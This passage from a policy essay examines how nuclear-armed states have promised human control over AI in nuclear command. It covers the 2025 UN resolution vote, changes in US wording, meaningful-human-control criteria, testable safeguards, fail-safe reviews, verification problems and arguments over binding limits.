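| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Covered | A human in the loop | A human in the loop |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | People play a "decisive role" | Not specified | Not specified |

Britain has also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of how it uses AI in its strategic systems. China said in a November 2025 white paper that humans must bear ultimate responsibility and keep the relevant weapons under their control. Pakistan supports the principle and wants every nuclear state to endorse it. Israel and North Korea have not made clear statements on it.

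Wider agreements on military AI have added little. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 60 countries affirmed human control over nuclear use, but China and Russia were not among them (Future of Life Institute, 2025). *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States included the allies' nuclear promise in a political declaration it drafted in 2023, but removed it before publication. The many countries that later endorsed the declaration therefore promised nothing specific about nuclear weapons.

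### The vote at the United Nations

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution proposed by Mexico and adopted on 1 December, demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies that put this control into practice, and to confirm that systems containing AI will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not binding, and it asks states only to share information voluntarily.

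United Nations members voted 118 to 9 for the resolution, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state supported it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

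Several governments explained their votes in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). India said that humans would decide on nuclear use, but that states did not yet agree on the concepts involved. It added that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text did not address what human control means specifically for nuclear weapons. Egypt also voted in favour, but regretted that Mexico had weakened the text to win over nuclear states that rejected it anyway.

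The American position is harder to establish. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States objected to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. But the United States was explaining its vote against a wider resolution on military AI. Britain and France did not oppose that resolution, so the same objection probably does not explain their votes on the nuclear one.

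The difference between the nuclear resolution and the three allies' own promise may be a better guide. The allies had already accepted human control over actions that inform a nuclear decision, but the resolution also asked them to publish how they would put that control into practice. Governments that keep nuclear command secret have an obvious reason to resist such disclosure.

### What changed in 2026

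In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the United States promised "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" in all cases. Its 2022 nuclear policy had promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" those decisions. The new wording may require less, although it sounds firmer. One officer somewhere in the warning process might satisfy it, whereas the old wording required a person at each critical step. The drafters may only have wanted to shorten the sentence, not to change the policy.

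The difference matters because AI already helps inform the people who run US nuclear forces. Kimball quotes Admiral Correll telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission and helped interpret vast amounts of data.

The nuclear states have hardly discussed the details with one another. The five recognised by the NPT have sponsored a dialogue on nuclear risks since 2009, but as of early 2025 it did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. Before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) urged them to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Axios reported that after the summit the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, and that the next exchange was due by November. An incident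 channel could help one side explain an accident caused by software, but the two governments would still have to negotiate any rules for nuclear command.

### A decision that would satisfy the promises

Suppose software filters the satellite data, labels a heat source as a missile attack, and drafts three responses. An officer approves each step within seconds, and the president picks a response. This would fully satisfy the US-China statement, and arguably the allies' promise too, because a person took part in every step, even though nobody checked whether there was an attack.

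In nuclear command, "human in the loop" used to mean that people verified and analysed the systems' output and dealt with technical problems, as well as deciding whether to launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, written for weapons in general, is narrower. It requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets, which a president could do without anyone having verified the warning.

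Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that preventing AI from controlling nuclear weapons does little to reduce the risk of an unintended launch. That is right for the United States today, where no official proposes to give AI control of a launch and software increasingly shapes what officials know. It would be less true of a state tempted to automate retaliation.

States could start to fill the gap by working from their own published procedures. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, as Su and colleagues describe it, refers to receiving data on missile launches, judging how serious a conventional threat is, and assessing damage to critical infrastructure. Russia could state whether software may do each of these tasks alone, may only advise, or may take no part. In India, a political council is the only body that can authorise nuclear use, and an executive council supplies it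 with information. A promise of human control over "decisions" could leave the executive council free to rely on any software.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them. If the reason for retaliating is that an attack is under way, evidence that there is no attack should change what the system does.
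- Its actions must trace back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for it.

An automatic retaliation system that fires because of an earthquake fails the first condition, even if everyone knows which leader switched it on. An officer who approves a warning without understanding how the software can fail does not satisfy the second, although someone else in the chain might. Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. An automatic alert could satisfy both if it reliably responds to the right evidence and a competent officer understands it. Because nobody can undo a launch, there are good reasons to require a person's approval for that as well.

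One difficulty is deciding whose reasons a command system should respond to, since one that responded perfectly to the president's would also carry out a rash order. Both conditions are also matters of degree, so a government could claim to meet them without changing anything. In December 2024, Russia opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. The objection is fair, but Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for people is no clearer.

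### Requirements that a command could test

The two conditions are easier to check when stated as practical requirements. Independent warnings, enough time and the ability to refuse help people respond to the facts. A tested fallback lets them continue when the software fails, and records let others trace a decision. No state has published a trial of all these requirements together, so the costs and prospects for verification below are judgements.

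| Requirement | How to test it | Main cost | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent warning sources | Feed a fault into one source and see whether the other still gives the right answer | Duplicate sensors, software and specialists | Partly, because radars and satellites are visible but software is not |
| Minimum time to decide | Time each step in surprise exercises | Possibly the loss of missiles in silos | Hardly, because leaders could drop the rule in a crisis |
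| Ability to refuse | Plant wrong advice and count how many officers reject it | Delays, and some rejected warnings that were correct | No |
| Tested fallback | Switch the software off during exercises | Staff and training that seem unnecessary most of the time | Partly, if it could observe exercises |
| Records | Ask outsiders to reconstruct a decision from the log | A log that spies would want to steal | Only if the state shared the log |

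The warning sources need independent software as well as independent sensors. Two programs trained on the same recordings might mistake the same reflection for a missile, and a command would discover this much sooner by testing with planted faults than by waiting for it to happen. If each source raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and a tenth of those alarms had a shared cause, both would be wrong together about once in 10,000 days. Ten years of service would then have only about a 30 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

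Guaranteeing the president a minimum time to decide has little downside unless it conflicts with launch under attack. Blair's timeline leaves 17 minutes between the first radar data and the first Russian explosions, and carrying out a launch takes about ten. A rule could therefore guarantee the president seven minutes with radar data and still let every silo missile leave in time. Guaranteeing ten minutes would put some of those missiles at risk. If a submarine fired from near the coast, even a short guarantee could rule out launching before the warheads landed.

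Such a rule would also bind officers more than the president, who could waive it. Kimball wants states to move away from prompt retaliation altogether. That would give leaders more time to decide than any rule that sets a number of minutes, but a government that doubts its weapons would survive an attack is unlikely to agree.

People who judge evidence and options should be able to refuse what they are given. A warning officer should be able to reject a classification, and a president should be able to reject every option on a menu and ask for another. If officers accepted all 50 wrong recommendations that trainers had planted, they would have the power to refuse under the rules but not in practice. Trainers would also have to count how often officers refused correct advice. A rival could read the rule that allows refusal but could not tell whether an officer who used it would lose a promotion.

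With a fallback, crews can do the work when the software is off. Exercises can expose large weaknesses quickly. If crews failed one time in ten, 30 independent exercises would have about a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. Rare failures are much harder to rule out. To be 95 per cent confident that crews fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, a command would need about 3,000 exercises without a failure. Five crews that each held one exercise a week would take more than 11 years to complete them, and changes in staff and equipment would make the early results less relevant. Shanahan says exercises are crucial but insufficient because no current simulation can capture all of nuclear command in a real crisis.

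Useful records would include the software version, the sensor data, the options the software discarded and the information each officer opened before deciding. They should also name the person who approved that version and could explain its known faults. Such records would help after a false alarm, though they might be useless after a nuclear war. If software had recorded the American conference calls about false alarms in 1979 and 1980, reviewers could have studied how officers reached each judgement.

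Kimball's speech also calls for "firebreaks", which would stop an automated system from taking any step towards nuclear use without human approval. Under this proposal, early-warning algorithms would have no physical connection to launch authority. This separation would be easy to adopt, since current US procedures already put people between the two, and it would prevent a software fault from launching weapons directly. But it would not stop a false warning from reaching the president, because an officer would still report it.

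### Fail-safe reviews

Someone has to check that a command meets such requirements and keeps meeting them. A nuclear fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of how well nuclear systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct such a review and include AI in it.

Isabelle Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. AI also spreads across many systems, so reviewers cannot examine it the way they would examine a single piece of hardware. The companies that build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officials do not understand the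 models.

A review team would therefore need both kinds of expertise, and it would have to look beyond nuclear command. If it traced every statement in the president's briefing back to its source, it might find that two intelligence reports that seemed to confirm each other both relied on the same program. A team that examined only the launch system would miss this.

Fail-safe reviews have limits. A government chooses which reviewers receive secret information and may ignore their findings. Software can also change between reviews, so a command might need a new check whenever it installed a major update. These checks would delay useful repairs as well as risky additions. The command might have to install an emergency security fix before checking it, and keep the old version ready in case the new one failed.

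Kimball, too, wants outside scrutiny, through independent audits and regular reports from military officials on how they use AI. In his July speech, he suggested a standing international group of experts to receive such reports. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of its journal *Arms Control Today*, argues for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

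### Could a rival check?

Nuclear treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missile silos. Software is much harder to verify because engineers can copy, hide or change it within minutes. An inspector who saw an approved program one day could not be sure that the command was still using it the next. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists recognising the difficulty of verification among five principles for using AI responsibly in this field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that countries may have no way to verify whether others maintain human control.

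A state would be as reluctant to share its source code to prove that a person was in control as it would be to prove that its retaliation was automatic.

Some safeguards are worth having even if the other side cheats. Suppose two rivals each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of launching by mistake, and independent warning checks would halve that chance for any state that adopts them. The combined annual risk would fall from about 0.2 per cent to about 0.15 per cent if one state adopted the checks, and to about 0.1 per cent if both did. Each state benefits from its own checks without having to trust its rival, and has a reason to help the rival adopt them too.

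Requiring a minimum time to decide on nuclear use may leave a state more exposed if its rival plans to strike first. The requirement is therefore poorly suited to an unverified agreement between states that depend on missiles in silos, although a state confident that its submarines would survive such a strike could adopt it alone.

### The case against binding limits

Opponents of binding limits can first cite the need for secrecy, since a detailed list of what software does in nuclear command would show hackers where to attack. States could publish the principles and results of their tests without describing the equipment, but a poor result might encourage an enemy to strike, and publishing only good results would reassure nobody.

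Cheating is a further problem. If one state gave up a useful tool and its rival secretly kept it, the honest state would lose an advantage and might never learn why. This is a strong objection to a general ban on AI in nuclear command, but a weaker one to a ban on automated launch, because a secret launch system would give a state little coercive power. An earlier study, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, advises against any use of AI for automated retaliation.

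Even a narrow ban needs careful wording, because a ban on "AI" in launch decisions might not cover a system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, which did not need machine learning to detect explosions or a loss of communications. The General Assembly's main demand avoids this problem by covering every nuclear command system, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology".

Binding limits could also take away tools that reduce mistakes. Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, compares AI with a president's current situation, which may allow only a few minutes and a short list of options. In the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, he suggests that decision-support software could help a president evaluate alternatives written for the crisis at hand, including the civilian harm each would cause. Experienced staff might give better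 advice than the software if they had days to work, but they would not have that long.

Kimball wants to prohibit using AI-assisted software to choose targets, both in prepared war plans and during a nuclear conflict. He fears that menus of options written by algorithms would leave out creative solutions.

Ford is right to compare the software with a hurried president rather than an ideal one. But a president with seven minutes could not check a new casualty estimate, and might treat a precise number as more certain than it was. Planners could get some of the benefit with less risk by using the software in peacetime, when lawyers and military staff have time to examine each option before it enters the black book. Peacetime review would not help in a crisis that nobody had planned for, which is where Ford's argument is strongest.

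A command could test that case before adopting or banning the tool. It could put former officials through the same simulated crises with and without the tool, and include some wrong estimates.
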